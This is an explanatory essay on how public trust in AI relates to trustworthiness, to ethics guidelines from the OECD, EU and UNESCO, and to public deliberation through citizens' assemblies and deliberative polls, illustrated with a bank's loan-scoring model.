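# Building Trust in AI Through Shared Ethical Guidelines and Long Public Deliberation

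## What trust in AI means and how ethics guidelines arose

Ethical guidelines for artificial intelligence are published statements of how people should build or use AI, and they carry no legal penalty by themselves. Governments, companies, research institutes and international bodies have issued many of them since 2017. Much of this work rests on the argument that people will accept AI in medicine, lending or public services only if they trust it, and that they will trust it only if its developers keep to principles that society has agreed on. A society reaches such agreement through long, broad deliberation.

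Some who hold this view predict that the public will withhold trust until the principles are in place, while others advise the public to do so. The advice could be right even if the prediction is wrong, because people often trust what does not deserve it.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trusting people from merely relying on them. In one of her examples, Immanuel Kant's neighbours could tell the time by his regular habits. If he had slept in one morning, he would have disappointed them but not betrayed them, because they had never depended on his good will. In another example, customers with nowhere else to go keep buying from a shop where someone has poisoned the food. They can rely on new security guards to frighten off poisoners, and on the shopkeeper's interest in his profits to keep him careful. They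 trust him only if they also count on him to wish them no harm. As a first approximation, Baier defined trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will".

Baier also described trust as a relation between three things: A trusts B with some valued thing C. B has discretion over how to look after C, within limits that both usually understand. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has exceeded those limits, even if she meant well.

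Philosophers disagree about whether trust requires good will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey article *Trust* sets out the main objections. People trust strangers without supposing that the strangers feel good will towards them, and a confidence trickster relies on his victim's good will without trusting the victim. Philosophers have proposed self-interest, moral commitment and virtue as alternative motives, but none is generally accepted. A definition that covers banks and ministries as well as friends is safer if it leaves the motive open. In this broader sense, trust means relying on a person, institution or system while expecting it to do what one depends on it for, and being vulnerable if it does not.

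Trust is an attitude of the person who depends on someone or something, while trustworthiness is the property of deserving that trust, whether or not anyone gives it. In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a lecture on audit, the philosopher Onora O'Neill complained that public debate talks endlessly about trust and hardly at all about trustworthiness. Polls encourage this habit. In 2007 the polling firm Ipsos MORI found that 90% of British respondents generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% trusted journalists. A patient can't use those figures to decide whether to believe a particular doctor, because she needs evidence of that doctor's honesty, competence and reliability. O'Neill gives examples of people trusting wrongly and of people wrongly refusing to trust. Investors handed billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, while some parents refused the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine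 and left their children exposed to a more dangerous disease.

More trust is therefore a poor goal. In a later talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill said that "Intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust is the proper aim." This is usually called warranted trust, meaning trust that people give to what is trustworthy and withhold from what is not. Good evidence helps but does not guarantee it, since a saver may have sound reasons for trusting a fund manager who turns out to be a thief. Better conduct does not guarantee it either, because the public may be unable to tell that an institution has become more trustworthy. O'Neill observed that two or three decades of stricter accountability in public life had coincided with falling trust, and suspected that one reason was that ordinary people could not use the evidence it produced.

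### Four things a loan applicant might distrust

Suppose a bank buys a scoring model from a software company. The model uses an applicant's records to estimate how likely she is to repay a loan, and the bank turns down anyone who scores below a cut-off. A financial regulator can inspect the bank. If the applicant says she does not trust the AI, she may mean any of four things.

A loan applicant depends on the model to score people like her accurately. She depends on the software company to have tested it properly and reported the results honestly, and on the bank to use it for a suitable purpose and to review a refusal if she disputes it. She also depends on the regulator to notice when either firm fails, and to act. Any one of these can fail while the others do not. The model may predict repayment very well while the bank uses its scores to find people desperate enough to accept a bad rate.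 The software company may have hidden a poor test result that happens not to affect her. Or the model, the software company and the bank may all do what they should in a country whose regulator has never investigated a case, in which event she has been lucky but has no way of knowing it.

Lahusen, Maggetti and Slavkovik (2024), in *Trust, trustworthiness and AI governance*, make a similar distinction for public authorities, separating doubts about what an AI system does, about whether officials can handle it properly, and about whether governments can regulate it. One of their cases is the Dutch tax authority, which used a self-learning algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits that proved biased against ethnic minorities and people on lower incomes. A better algorithm would have resolved doubts about the system itself, but not about the officials using it or the government's ability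 to regulate it.

*Conditional Values* (2026), a study of public attitudes to AI, warns against treating trust in a system's competence, in technology companies and in regulators as interchangeable. Some people welcome AI because they trust the institutions that will steer it. Others welcome it because they think those institutions are corrupt or biased and hope a machine will be less so. For example, a loan applicant who once met a prejudiced loan officer might prefer to have a model assess the application.

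The applicant also never chose the model, and may not know that it exists. Knowles and Richards (2021) start from this situation in *The Sanction of Authority*. Most research on trust in AI concerns a user who evaluates a particular product and decides whether to adopt it. They argue that the general public are subject to AI rather than users of it, and cannot assess one system, let alone all the systems that affect them. The public can judge, at least roughly, whether somebody sets rules for AI and visibly enforces them.

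### The objection that software can only be relied on

Several philosophers think the phrase "trustworthy AI" is a mistake. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) gives the full argument, which uses three accounts of trust. On all three, A trusts B only if A is confident that B will do something, believes B is competent to do it, and is vulnerable to B's actions. The rational account requires only this and ignores B's motives. The affective account adds that B acts out of good will towards A. The normative account adds that B has a commitment to A and can appropriately be blamed for breaking it. On the last two accounts, a failure by B can be a betrayal.

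Software can meet the conditions that all three accounts share. Ryan argues that it cannot meet the additional ones, because it feels nothing about the person who depends on it and nobody can hold it responsible. A lift that breaks down only disappoints the people waiting for it. The rational account fits AI, but Ryan holds that it describes reliance rather than trust.

There is also a practical worry. If people say the loan model has "broken the applicant's trust", attention moves away from the bank and the software company, which could have prevented the harm and can pay for it. Ryan therefore wants people to say "reliable AI" and keep the word "trustworthy" for organisations and the individuals in them. He was criticising the European Commission's expert group on AI, which had listed the technology itself among the things people should be able to trust, along with the organisations behind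 it and the wider social and technical systems around it. Thomas Metzinger, a member of the group, called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense". *Keep Trusting*, a defence of the term, responds to his criticism.

The most common reply accepts most of this but places the trust in the people and organisations behind AI. Duenser and Douglas (2023), in *Who to Trust, How and Why*, describe a "duality of trust" in which people rely on the technology and trust its supplier. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) extends this trust to the institutions, professionals and accountability mechanisms around a system. It adds that people who have experienced surveillance or discrimination may rationally distrust AI even where it formally complies with ethical principles. Ryan also accepts trust in people and organisations. In an example he discusses, users of the auction site eBay rely on the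 website to work and trust the company to deal with fraud. The two sides therefore disagree less than their language suggests, and "trust in AI" can serve as shorthand for relying on a system and trusting the people and organisations responsible for it.

A bolder reply rejects the human model of trust and holds that an AI system is trustworthy if it meets the obligations that come with its function, regardless of feelings. But a system can perform its function perfectly even when that function works against the person concerned. It seems wrong to call a model trustworthy when its purpose is to find the borrowers who will put up with the worst terms.

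Advocates of redirecting trust do not always point out that strict enforcement may give people good reason to rely on AI companies while doing little to make them trust those companies. Ryan borrows the example of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. They can rely on him, but they do not trust him. Similarly, if a bank treats applicants fairly only for fear of a fine, an applicant can rely on the bank, but her trust, if she has any, is in the regulator. Whether reliance without trust is a shortcoming depends on what one wanted trust for.

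### Ways of asking the public, and ways of binding a company

Claims that "the public has been consulted" or that a company "has committed to" something can describe very different arrangements, for example on the question of whether banks should let a model refuse loans without a human check.

In a poll, pollsters ask a sample of people the question and count their answers. The respondents don't need to know anything about lending, and they never hear from anyone who disagrees with them. In a consultation, the regulator publishes a draft rule and invites comments. Anyone may reply, though banks and campaign groups have more reason to do so than most borrowers. The regulator then decides how to interpret the replies. In a bargain, the banks might accept a human check on large loans in return for an extra year to comply. Each side gives something up, but neither has to change its mind.

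Deliberation is an exchange of reasons among people who are informed and prepared to change their minds. A group might spend several weekends learning how a lending model works, question a lender and an applicant the model rejected, and argue among themselves before recommending anything. Their recommendation may differ considerably from what they would have told a pollster at the start. Deliberation is also slower and more expensive than polling, and it involves far fewer people.

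Any of these can produce an ethical guideline, a voluntary commitment or a law. "Lenders should use AI fairly" is an ethical guideline. A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise about its conduct that no law obliges it to keep, such as a bank's announcement that it will test its model for bias every year. A law would require the test and let an authority punish a bank that skips it. The same statement can take all three forms in turn, and sometimes its wording remains "should" long after readers have begun to interpret it as "must".

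### From Asilomar to the amended AI Act

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, held a conference at Asilomar in California that produced 23 principles for AI.

In April 2019 the European Commission's expert group published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. In May 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its own AI principles. In February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper proposing an "ecosystem of trust" and opened a public consultation on it.

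The Commission proposed a regulation in April 2021. That November the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*.

The EU published its AI Act in July 2024, and the Act entered into force on 1 August. In *The trustification of AI* (2024), a study of how AI policy came to use the language of trust, Bareis found no definition of trust in the EU's framework.

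In June 2026 the European Parliament adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that delays some requirements of the EU's AI Act. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argued that the amendment mainly gave Brussels more time. The Act takes full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026.

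### Five positions

People who want AI to deserve public trust disagree about what should come first.

- Agree on principles first: developers and governments should settle on a short set of shared principles, which people of different moral and religious views can accept, and build everything else on it.
- Let the public deliberate: a cross-section of ordinary people, with time and good information, should work out what AI may be used for, because experts and companies have no authority to decide it for them.
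- Rely on binding law: the public has no good reason to trust AI until an authority with real powers makes rules for it and punishes those who break them.
- Postpone irreversible choices: humanity should first make itself safe from catastrophe and then deliberate for a long time before it does anything with AI that later generations cannot undo.
- Stop aiming at consensus: people will go on disagreeing about values, and institutions should help them live with the disagreement and contest decisions instead of trying to remove it.

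Many people hold several of these views at once. The disagreements are about questions that evidence can partly settle. One is whether people who endorse the same principle still agree when they apply it to a case, such as deciding which mistakes a loan model should be allowed to make. Others are whether any company or government has changed course because a public deliberation recommended it, and whether anyone can turn a word like "fairness" into a rule that an inspector can check. People also disagree about whether any of this makes the public trust AI more, whether that trust would be warranted, and how much of this work anyone can finish before the systems change.

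## The case for agreeing on shared principles first

The case for starting with principles is that people who disagree about religion and morality can still accept the same short list of principles for AI. Once they accept it, developers, users and governments know what to expect of one another. People can reasonably trust others when they know what to expect of them and have good reason to expect it.

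This reasoning underlies much of the work of the OECD, UNESCO, the EU's expert group and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, and it still has official support. In September 2026 the head of Saudi Arabia's data authority told a UNESCO forum that countries should govern AI from common principles and adapt their policies to their own priorities and cultures, according to Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026).

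### Agreement without a shared morality

*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) starts from moral disagreement. Even a developer who had found the true moral theory could not persuade everyone of it because, as the philosopher John Rawls argued, reasonable people continue to hold different beliefs about value. Building the theory into AI anyway would impose it on those who reject it. Gabriel therefore looks for principles that people could accept as fair while keeping their own beliefs.

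Rawls used the term "overlapping consensus" for agreement in which people accept the same principles but reach them from different moral or religious views. For example, people might agree that a bank must not refuse a loan because of the applicant's ethnicity. A Christian may accept this principle because all people are equal before God, a utilitarian because discrimination makes people worse off, and a constitutional lawyer because a state owes its citizens equal treatment. Each has a reason to keep to the principle when it becomes inconvenient, so their agreement should last longer than a truce.

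Gabriel's main candidate for a worldwide overlapping consensus is human rights. Some people support them because they hold life sacred, others because they see a contract between citizen and state, and others because rights have worked well to limit harm. Scholars have found justifications for them in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. However, rights against being harmed, which have the widest support, give designers little guidance on what an AI system should aim for. Rights to goods such as health care would give more guidance, but fewer people accept them.

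Floridi and his colleagues took a similar approach in 2018 with a framework called AI4People. As Gabriel notes, it drew partly on medical ethics, where doctors often work from a few principles that are more specific than a moral theory and more general than a rule. The framework kept the four principles of medical ethics (do good, avoid harm, respect autonomy, be just) and added the principle that people should be able to understand how an AI system works and who is responsible for it.

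The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a looser arrangement, the incompletely theorised agreement, in which people agree on a rule or an outcome without agreeing on the reasons for it. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, recommend it for AI policy where a practical problem is urgent and the underlying dispute is unlikely to end soon. They cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a past success. They wanted two groups of researchers to cooperate, one worried about present harms such as discrimination and the other about far more advanced AI. Both groups might support rules against AI that manipulates citizens, the first to stop companies and governments from steering people's behaviour now, and the second to stop one generation from fixing its values permanently.

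Stix and Maas support agreeing on principles first less strongly than they initially appear to. They warn that such agreements may break down as AI changes, and may cut short a discussion that would have led to a better policy. They think the worst result is agreement on a vague principle such as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", because the parties then stop arguing without having settled on any policy. They would prefer agreement on something like a certification scheme with named safety tests. A reader convinced by them might want banks and campaigners to skip a principle of fairness and agree on an annual bias test. Rawls gives stronger support for starting with principles.

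### How far published guidelines overlap

For *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines*, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 AI ethics documents in five languages, 88% of them published after 2016. They searched until late April 2019, using four web pages that listed such documents, Google results for six phrases such as "AI principles", and references in the documents they found. They tagged the ethical content of each document and sorted the tags into eleven principles.

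No principle appeared in all 84 documents. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, avoiding harm and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. The other six principles each appeared in fewer than half of the documents, including trust in 28 and solidarity in 6.

These counts show that the documents covered the same concerns, but are weaker evidence of agreement on principles. The justice and fairness category, for example, included bias, diversity, accessibility and the right to redress, so two documents could both count towards it without sharing a recommendation. Jobin and colleagues also found substantial disagreement about what the principles meant and how to carry them out.

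The number of guidelines kept growing. *Building Consensus for Responsible AI in Healthcare* (Elmore, Mello and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 200 sets by the early 2020s, most of them still rather abstract.

### How the EU, the OECD and UNESCO wrote their principles

The European Commission's expert group published a draft in December 2018, took comments from more than 500 contributors, and issued its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* the following April. The guidelines contain seven requirements:

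- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability

For a bank with a loan-scoring model, shared principles would mean, among other things, that an employee can overrule the model, applicants' records stay secure, applicants know a model is scoring them, and someone is accountable for its mistakes.

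The OECD's AI principles began with a group of more than 50 experts from government, industry, trade unions, civil society and universities. An OECD committee turned their work into a draft, which ministers adopted in May 2019. Five principles apply to everyone who builds or runs AI: inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being; respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. In five further recommendations, the OECD calls on governments to invest in research, support the wider AI ecosystem, create a suitable policy environment, prepare workers for change and cooperate internationally.

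The second principle had the shorter heading "human-centred values and fairness" until ministers revised the text in May 2024, by which time chatbots and image generators had spread. In its implementation report (2024), written just before the revision, the OECD proposed new wording on disinformation, the misuse of AI systems and ways to deal with a system that behaves harmfully. The OECD (2024) announced that the revised principles cover privacy, intellectual property, safety and the integrity of information more directly, and that they had 47 adherents, including the EU.

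UNESCO consulted far more widely. In March 2020 its Director-General appointed 24 experts from all the world's regions, who wrote a first version in six weeks. Over the summer UNESCO received more than 800 responses to an online consultation and held regional meetings with more than 500 participants. Its partners ran workshops, including some citizen deliberations, for about 500 more. The consultation produced more than 50,000 comments, according to UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). It also included Google, Facebook and Microsoft, according to IFACCA (2020), a federation of arts councils.

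Delegates from 102 member states then negotiated the text online in April and June 2021. They covered so little in April that they added more than 40 hours of meetings, in which they went through over 300 amendments to 108 paragraphs. UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021) describes how they settled their differences. Some states objected to calling too many things rights, so the delegates kept the word for privacy but dropped it for access to information and for being told about algorithmic processing. Iran and Russia failed to remove a reference to the precedence of human rights, but Russia succeeded in adding that states would apply the text "on a voluntary basis". Many delegates withdrew amendments that nobody else supported.

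UNESCO reported that its 193 member states adopted the *Recommendation* by acclamation in November 2021. The draft they negotiated had four values, ten principles and eleven policy areas, and the final text (2021) keeps those three categories.

Elmore and colleagues distinguish consensus, in which people come to agree about a common good, from compromise, in which they make concessions without changing their core views. By that standard, much of the UNESCO text is compromise. Rawls's theory requires more than compromise, because a government that accepted a clause only to end negotiations has no reason of its own to follow it.

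### What shared principles let people expect

If countries define "AI system" differently, a software company that wants to sell its loan model to banks in several of them cannot tell which rules apply to its product, and a regulator in one country can make little use of a finding from another. The OECD's definition has reduced this problem. According to the OECD, the EU used the definition in the AI Act and the Council of Europe used it in its convention on AI. *Evolving with innovation*, an OECD blog post, argues that common definitions allow national rules to differ without conflicting, and that a non-binding text lets each government proceed at its own pace.

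The blog post also explains that the OECD avoided the word "ethics" because ethics depends on values that vary between cultures. It chose more specific terms instead, but one of them, "human-centred values", still refers to values, which suggests that the problem is hard to avoid.

The OECD offers national policy as evidence that its principles work. Only a few countries had an AI strategy in 2017. By early 2024, 41 of the 46 states that had signed up to the principles had one, and several, including Italy and Korea, told the OECD that they had drawn on the principles. But governments had many reasons to write AI strategies, and some of the 41 would surely have done so anyway. The shared definition is better evidence, since legislators copied it into binding texts.

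Medical research provides an older precedent. American researchers once worked from several different sets of ethical principles for experiments on people, which an expert commission brought together in the Belmont Report in 1979. Elmore and colleagues point out that the report became the foundation for the boards that review such research, and that federal agencies later wrote its principles into a common regulation. This is probably the best historical support for agreeing on principles first, although advocates of binding law can cite it too, because the principles became law.

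Elmore and colleagues hope to repeat this with the Coalition for Health AI, an American non-profit where they have all volunteered. In 2023 and 2024 the coalition surveyed people at more than 100 organisations and convened over 60 experts to write a guide to responsible AI in health care. Elmore and colleagues argue that people are more likely to adopt guidelines in which they recognise their own concerns. The coalition twice revised its outline of an AI system's life cycle because contributors asked for extra stages. But including everyone's concerns made the guide long, and after publication developers and hospitals complained that it was too complex to adopt easily.

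### From expectations to trust

The last step of the argument depends on what trust is. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *AI and Ethics*, borrow a definition in which a person's trust in an AI system is her own current estimate of the probability that the system will later behave as she prefers. She trusts the system if that estimate is above some threshold.

On this definition, a loan applicant needs to know which behaviour she is estimating. If she takes "fair" to mean that the model ignores her postcode, and the bank takes it to mean that the model is equally accurate for all groups, the bank can keep its promise and still disappoint her. A specific enough shared principle gives them both the same behaviour to consider. Baier's account of trust supports a similar conclusion because it relies on limits that both sides understand. People have had little time to form a shared understanding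 of such limits for AI, and guidelines are one way to write them down.

But an applicant can know what the bank ought to do without having reason to think it will do it. Zhu and colleagues accept that principles fall far short of ensuring trustworthiness, and they want developers to produce evidence suited to the people who have to judge it. An applicant who trusts the bank more just because she has read its principles may be a victim of ethics washing, the use of ethical statements to improve a reputation without changing conduct. Shared principles make warranted trust easier to give by telling people what to look for evidence of, but they don't supply that evidence.

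### An expert panel on trust in medical AI

Starke and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care*, tried to reach agreement on trust itself. Researchers in different disciplines were using the word to mean different things, so five organisers assembled a panel of 18 from fields including computer science, medicine, philosophy and the social sciences. They invited some directly and chose others from respondents to a call for abstracts.

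The panel met in Lausanne for three days in September 2022. It agreed on five questions to ask about any medical AI system: where people use it, who is involved, what shapes their view of it, what makes it trustworthy, and what follows if they trust it. The panel also chose five cases, keeping only those that every member considered both representative and distinct. Small groups each wrote up one case. The whole panel then compared the cases, commented in writing and approved a joint text.

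One case was a program that reads chest X-rays, reports on the normal ones by itself and sends the rest to a radiologist. In a test on about 10,000 Finnish X-rays, it caught 99.8% of the abnormal ones but cleared only 36.4% of the normal ones. A radiologist therefore has good reason to trust it when it calls a scan normal, but much less when it flags one. Another case was Optum software that American hospitals used to decide which patients should get extra care. It predicted patients' needs from the cost of their past treatment, and so underestimated the needs of Black patients. The other cases were a warning system for circulatory failure in intensive care, a website that tracks disease outbreaks, and a robotic hand support that stroke patients control with brain signals.

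The panel agreed that trusting medical AI means giving it discretion over a health-care task and being vulnerable if it fails, which is close to Baier's account. It also agreed that only warranted trust is worth promoting. Accuracy and openness from developers mattered in all five cases, but the kind of openness differed, since a stroke patient at home needs different information from a radiologist. The panel concluded that institutions should focus on using these tools in a trustworthy way instead of trying to increase trust, which marketing could do without improving the tools.

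The study shows that people from disciplines with different ideas of trust can agree on a definition and a useful list of questions. But it was a fairly easy test of agreement. Starke and colleagues acknowledge that their recruitment favoured people who already thought trust was a useful concept for AI, so the panel did not have to win over critics like Ryan. The panel also included no patients or nurses.

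### The objection that a few rich countries wrote the principles

An overlapping consensus does not bind people who had no part in reaching it, and those who have taken part mostly came from rich countries. American and British organisations issued 34 of the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues collected. No African or South American country had issued one of its own, though the search, which covered five European languages, may have missed some. Companies issued 19 of the documents, more than any other group. Sixteen of the 18 experts on the health-care panel were based in Europe. For reasons like these, Gabriel thought it premature to speak of an overlapping consensus on AI. He wanted principles that came from a genuinely intercultural process, that gave concrete guidance, and that people still supported after seeing them in practice.

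Defenders of shared principles can reply that UNESCO has since done much of what the critics asked. Its drafters came from every region, and its member states include nearly every country. The process also brought in non-Western ideas. UNESCO reported that when the United Kingdom asked where a paragraph on living in interconnected societies came from, the answer was Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which a person is a person through other people.

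This is a good reply to the charge that rich countries wrote the principles for everyone else, but a less convincing one to the charge that few people drafted them. Only 48 member states sent written comments on the first draft, and about half took part in the negotiations. The United States, where many of the largest AI companies are based, attended as an observer because it was not then a member. Agreeing to the text also committed states to little, because they would apply it voluntarily. The delegates spoke for governments, some of which do not let their own citizens debate such questions freely. Members of the public could answer the online survey or join a workshop, but they had no part in the decision.

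## The case for letting a cross-section of the public deliberate

Supporters of public deliberation want ordinary people to work out the principles or the policy themselves, instead of only commenting as they did at UNESCO. They usually recommend a citizens' assembly, in which randomly selected people learn about an issue, deliberate and make recommendations.

*Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) made an early proposal for AI. A global assembly would draw up a bill of rights for AI, and local assemblies would write policies suited to their own countries. Hélène Landemore is a political theorist at Yale. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, also worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a policy organisation, on "alignment assemblies", which TIME described as online forums where citizens discuss how people should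 use AI. James Fishkin of Stanford University developed a related method, the deliberative poll.

Supporters make three arguments, about legitimacy, knowledge and independence. Because these arguments rest on different premises, a reader can accept one without the others.

### Legitimacy: those affected should decide

In 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. How much harm to accept is a question of values, and knowing how to build AI gives nobody special authority to answer it. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, similarly criticizes a statement that more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed in July 2026. The signatories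 called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to steer AI, and mentioned society only as the beneficiary.

The argument has three premises:

- People who have to live with a decision have a claim to share in making it.
- Elections do not give them a real share in decisions about AI.
- A randomly selected group can exercise that share for everyone else, because it resembles them and any of them might have been in it.

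In support of the second premise, Tang told the AI Now Institute that voting every few years is "a very thin stream of data". Austin cites a poll in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards even if these slowed AI development, while their government was pushing for faster development. The poll is some evidence of a gap between policy and opinion, but supporters of deliberation should be careful about relying on it, since they also hold that polls record first impressions.

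The third premise is the most disputed. In *Politics Without Politicians*, Claudia Chwalisz interviewed Landemore, who had helped oversee a French citizens' assembly on assisted dying. When a member asked why this assembly had less power than an earlier one on climate, the president of the National Assembly replied that the members reflected the country's diversity but had "no legitimacy to decide". Voters can't remove people chosen by lottery, as they can members of parliament.

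Landemore answers that assemblies tend to reach conclusions the wider public accepts. She says polls found majority support for 13 of the French climate assembly's 14 main proposals. The exception, a lower speed limit on motorways, was also the least popular proposal inside the assembly. But public support for a proposal does not give an assembly the right to impose it. Her other example, from Michigan, answers this objection better. The state amended its constitution to let 13 ordinary voters (four Republicans, four Democrats and five independents) draw its electoral maps. Their authority came from the constitution, and a legislature could presumably give an assembly on AI a similar mandate.

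The argument is most attractive when nobody can ask every affected person. A company that trains a model on millions of people's messages and photographs, for example, cannot realistically get consent from all of them. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "consent assembly" that could give consent on everyone's behalf, refuse it, or set conditions. So far this is only a design. Kyi and colleagues accept that a majority might agree to something that harms a minority, and suggest that some vulnerable groups may need to make their own decisions. An assembly that closely resembles the population can therefore still be the wrong group to decide for some people.

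### Knowledge: different people miss different things

*Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters* (Landemore, 2012) argues that a group's collective intelligence in politics depends more on its cognitive diversity than on its members' individual ability. Cognitive diversity means differences in how people see a problem and try to solve it. *Deliberation, cognitive diversity, and democratic inclusiveness* (Landemore, 2012) uses this idea to argue for choosing representatives at random, because only a limited number of people can deliberate together and a lottery is a good way to keep that small group varied.

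Suppose a loan model treats irregular income as a sign of bad character. Five engineers each have an 80% chance of noticing this flaw, but they trained together and think so alike that either all of them notice or none does, so the group misses it 20% of the time. Eight loan applicants with very different lives each have only a 30% chance of noticing, but their chances are independent, so all eight miss it only about 6% of the time. The applicants are more likely to catch the flaw as a group, even though each is less likely than an engineer to notice it alone.

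However, the result depends on how likely each applicant is to notice the flaw. If each has a 5% chance, the group misses it 66% of the time. The argument therefore holds only if people are reasonably competent at the task, make different mistakes, and recognise a good point when somebody else makes it.

*Democracy Isn't That Smart (But We Can Make It Smarter)* (2016) points out how heavily Landemore relies on work by Lu Hong and Scott Page. In their simulations, problem-solvers search for the highest of many values arranged in a circle. Each uses its own fixed set of step sizes until none of its steps leads to a higher value, and then the next one continues from there. Randomly chosen teams often beat teams of the best individual performers, because the best performers used similar steps and got stuck in the same places. Hong and Page also proved a theorem to this effect. *Fatal errors and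 misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) criticizes both the theorem and Landemore's use of it.

Two of the theorem's assumptions are hard to apply to politics. The first is that whenever the search stops before reaching the best answer, someone in the pool can improve on it, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. The second is that everyone agrees which of two answers is better. People discussing lending may disagree about whether a bank's losses matter more than an applicant's second chance, and they may get stuck on that before they find anyone's mistakes. The knowledge argument is a good reason to add varied people to a review by experts, but a much weaker reason to replace the experts.

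### Independence: no seat or funder to protect

Officials who struggle to understand AI tend to turn to people who have developed or invested in it, according to *Lost in Translation* (2025), a study of government consultations on AI in the United States, Colombia and Australia. Many of those advisers have ties to the major suppliers. Members of an assembly chosen by lottery do not have to fund campaigns or win re-election, as politicians do, and they serve only until the assembly ends.

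Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, apply this to the race between AI companies and between countries. They compare it to a "stag hunt", where everyone does best by cooperating but each will cooperate only if confident that the others will too. Companies and governments might all prefer a slower pace if they could be sure their rivals had slowed down. Inspectors engaged by the companies and using the companies' own risk thresholds cannot give a rival government that assurance. Landemore and Tang therefore want a global assembly independent of the companies and national governments.

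Choosing members by lottery makes them independent in only some respects. They may still own shares in a technology company or work for one, so organisers normally exclude people with a professional interest in the subject. The lottery also does nothing about the interests of whoever pays for the assembly and chooses its question. Members don't have to worry about re-election, which also means they face no penalty for a careless decision.

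### How a citizens' assembly works

Suppose a government wants to know whether banks should let a model refuse loans without a human check. It must first write the question, and whoever writes it has considerable influence. Someone who asks "How should banks use lending models?" assumes that banks should use them.

The organisers then select members by sortition, or selection by lot, usually adjusted so that the group mirrors the population. According to Kyi and colleagues, organisers usually invite roughly 10,000 to 30,000 people at random. Those willing to take part enter a second lottery with quotas for characteristics such as age, gender and social class, which produces an assembly of about 30 to 200 people.

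The quotas are necessary because volunteers are not typical of the public, but they make volunteers' chances of selection less equal. Suppose 1,000 people volunteer for 100 seats, and 400 of them are over 65 in a country where that age group is 20% of the population. Those 400 compete for 20 seats, so each has a 5% chance, while each of the 600 younger volunteers has about a 13% chance of getting one of the other 80. Computer scientists have written selection algorithms that keep the chances as equal as the quotas allow, and organisers have used one of them in at least 40 assemblies. Quotas for age and class may also miss the differences that matter most. Kyi and colleagues suggest that an assembly on personal data may also need a range of attitudes to privacy, and an assembly on AI could similarly fill up with enthusiasts or opponents.

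The members then spend between a day and a few months learning about the subject. The experts they question should disagree with one another, since members who hear only one side have little to deliberate about.

Members then discuss what they have heard, both in small groups and all together. A neutral facilitator runs the discussion, and the organisers plan the seating so that people meet others with different backgrounds and opinions. Members usually exchange experiences and arguments before the organisers tell them they need to reach a decision.

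Members or facilitators draft the recommendations, and the members vote on them. Organisers often forward only those that win more than 75% support. In 2026 an assembly of 40 residents in Snohomish County, Washington, approved 35 of more than 50 proposals on how their local government should use AI, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. Agreement is typically high. Kyi and colleagues cite a study in which three-quarters of assembly proposals had more than 90% support. Such high support may mean that members persuaded one another, but it can also mean that a proposal was too vague to oppose.

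Finally, the authority that asked the question should respond to the recommendations. In Ireland, a parliamentary committee reviews an assembly's recommendations and reports to the government. Recommendations are often not binding, but the authority may have to give reasons for rejecting them. Without such a duty, the government in the lending example could publish the report and proceed with its original plan.

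### How a deliberative poll differs

Fishkin's method, described in Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, measures opinion instead of producing recommendations. Researchers poll a random sample on an issue and invite its members to spend a weekend discussing it. The participants receive balanced briefing papers, talk in small groups with trained moderators, and put questions to competing experts and politicians. Then they answer the original questions again. The change in their answers is meant to show what the public would think with the time and information to consider the issue.

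People's opinions can change substantially over a weekend of deliberation. In a South Korean poll in 2011, support for the country having nuclear weapons fell from 53% to 34%. In Britain in 2010, support for making politicians and officials disclose all their communications with lobbyists fell from 89% to 59%. Deliberation can also move answers in different political directions. In Sofia in 2007, the share of participants who wanted Roma people to live in separate neighbourhoods fell from 43% to 21%, while the share who agreed that Roma neighbourhoods bred crime and disease rose from 60% to 69%.

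A government can compare these figures with an ordinary poll, which it cannot easily do with an assembly's report. Participants don't have to agree on a text, so minority views remain visible. But they can only answer the questions the researchers wrote. If the question is whether a bank's model should be allowed to refuse loans, participants can't propose letting it approve loans but never refuse them, as an assembly could. A before-and-after comparison also cannot show by itself whether people changed their minds because of the arguments, the briefing papers or the people they met that weekend.

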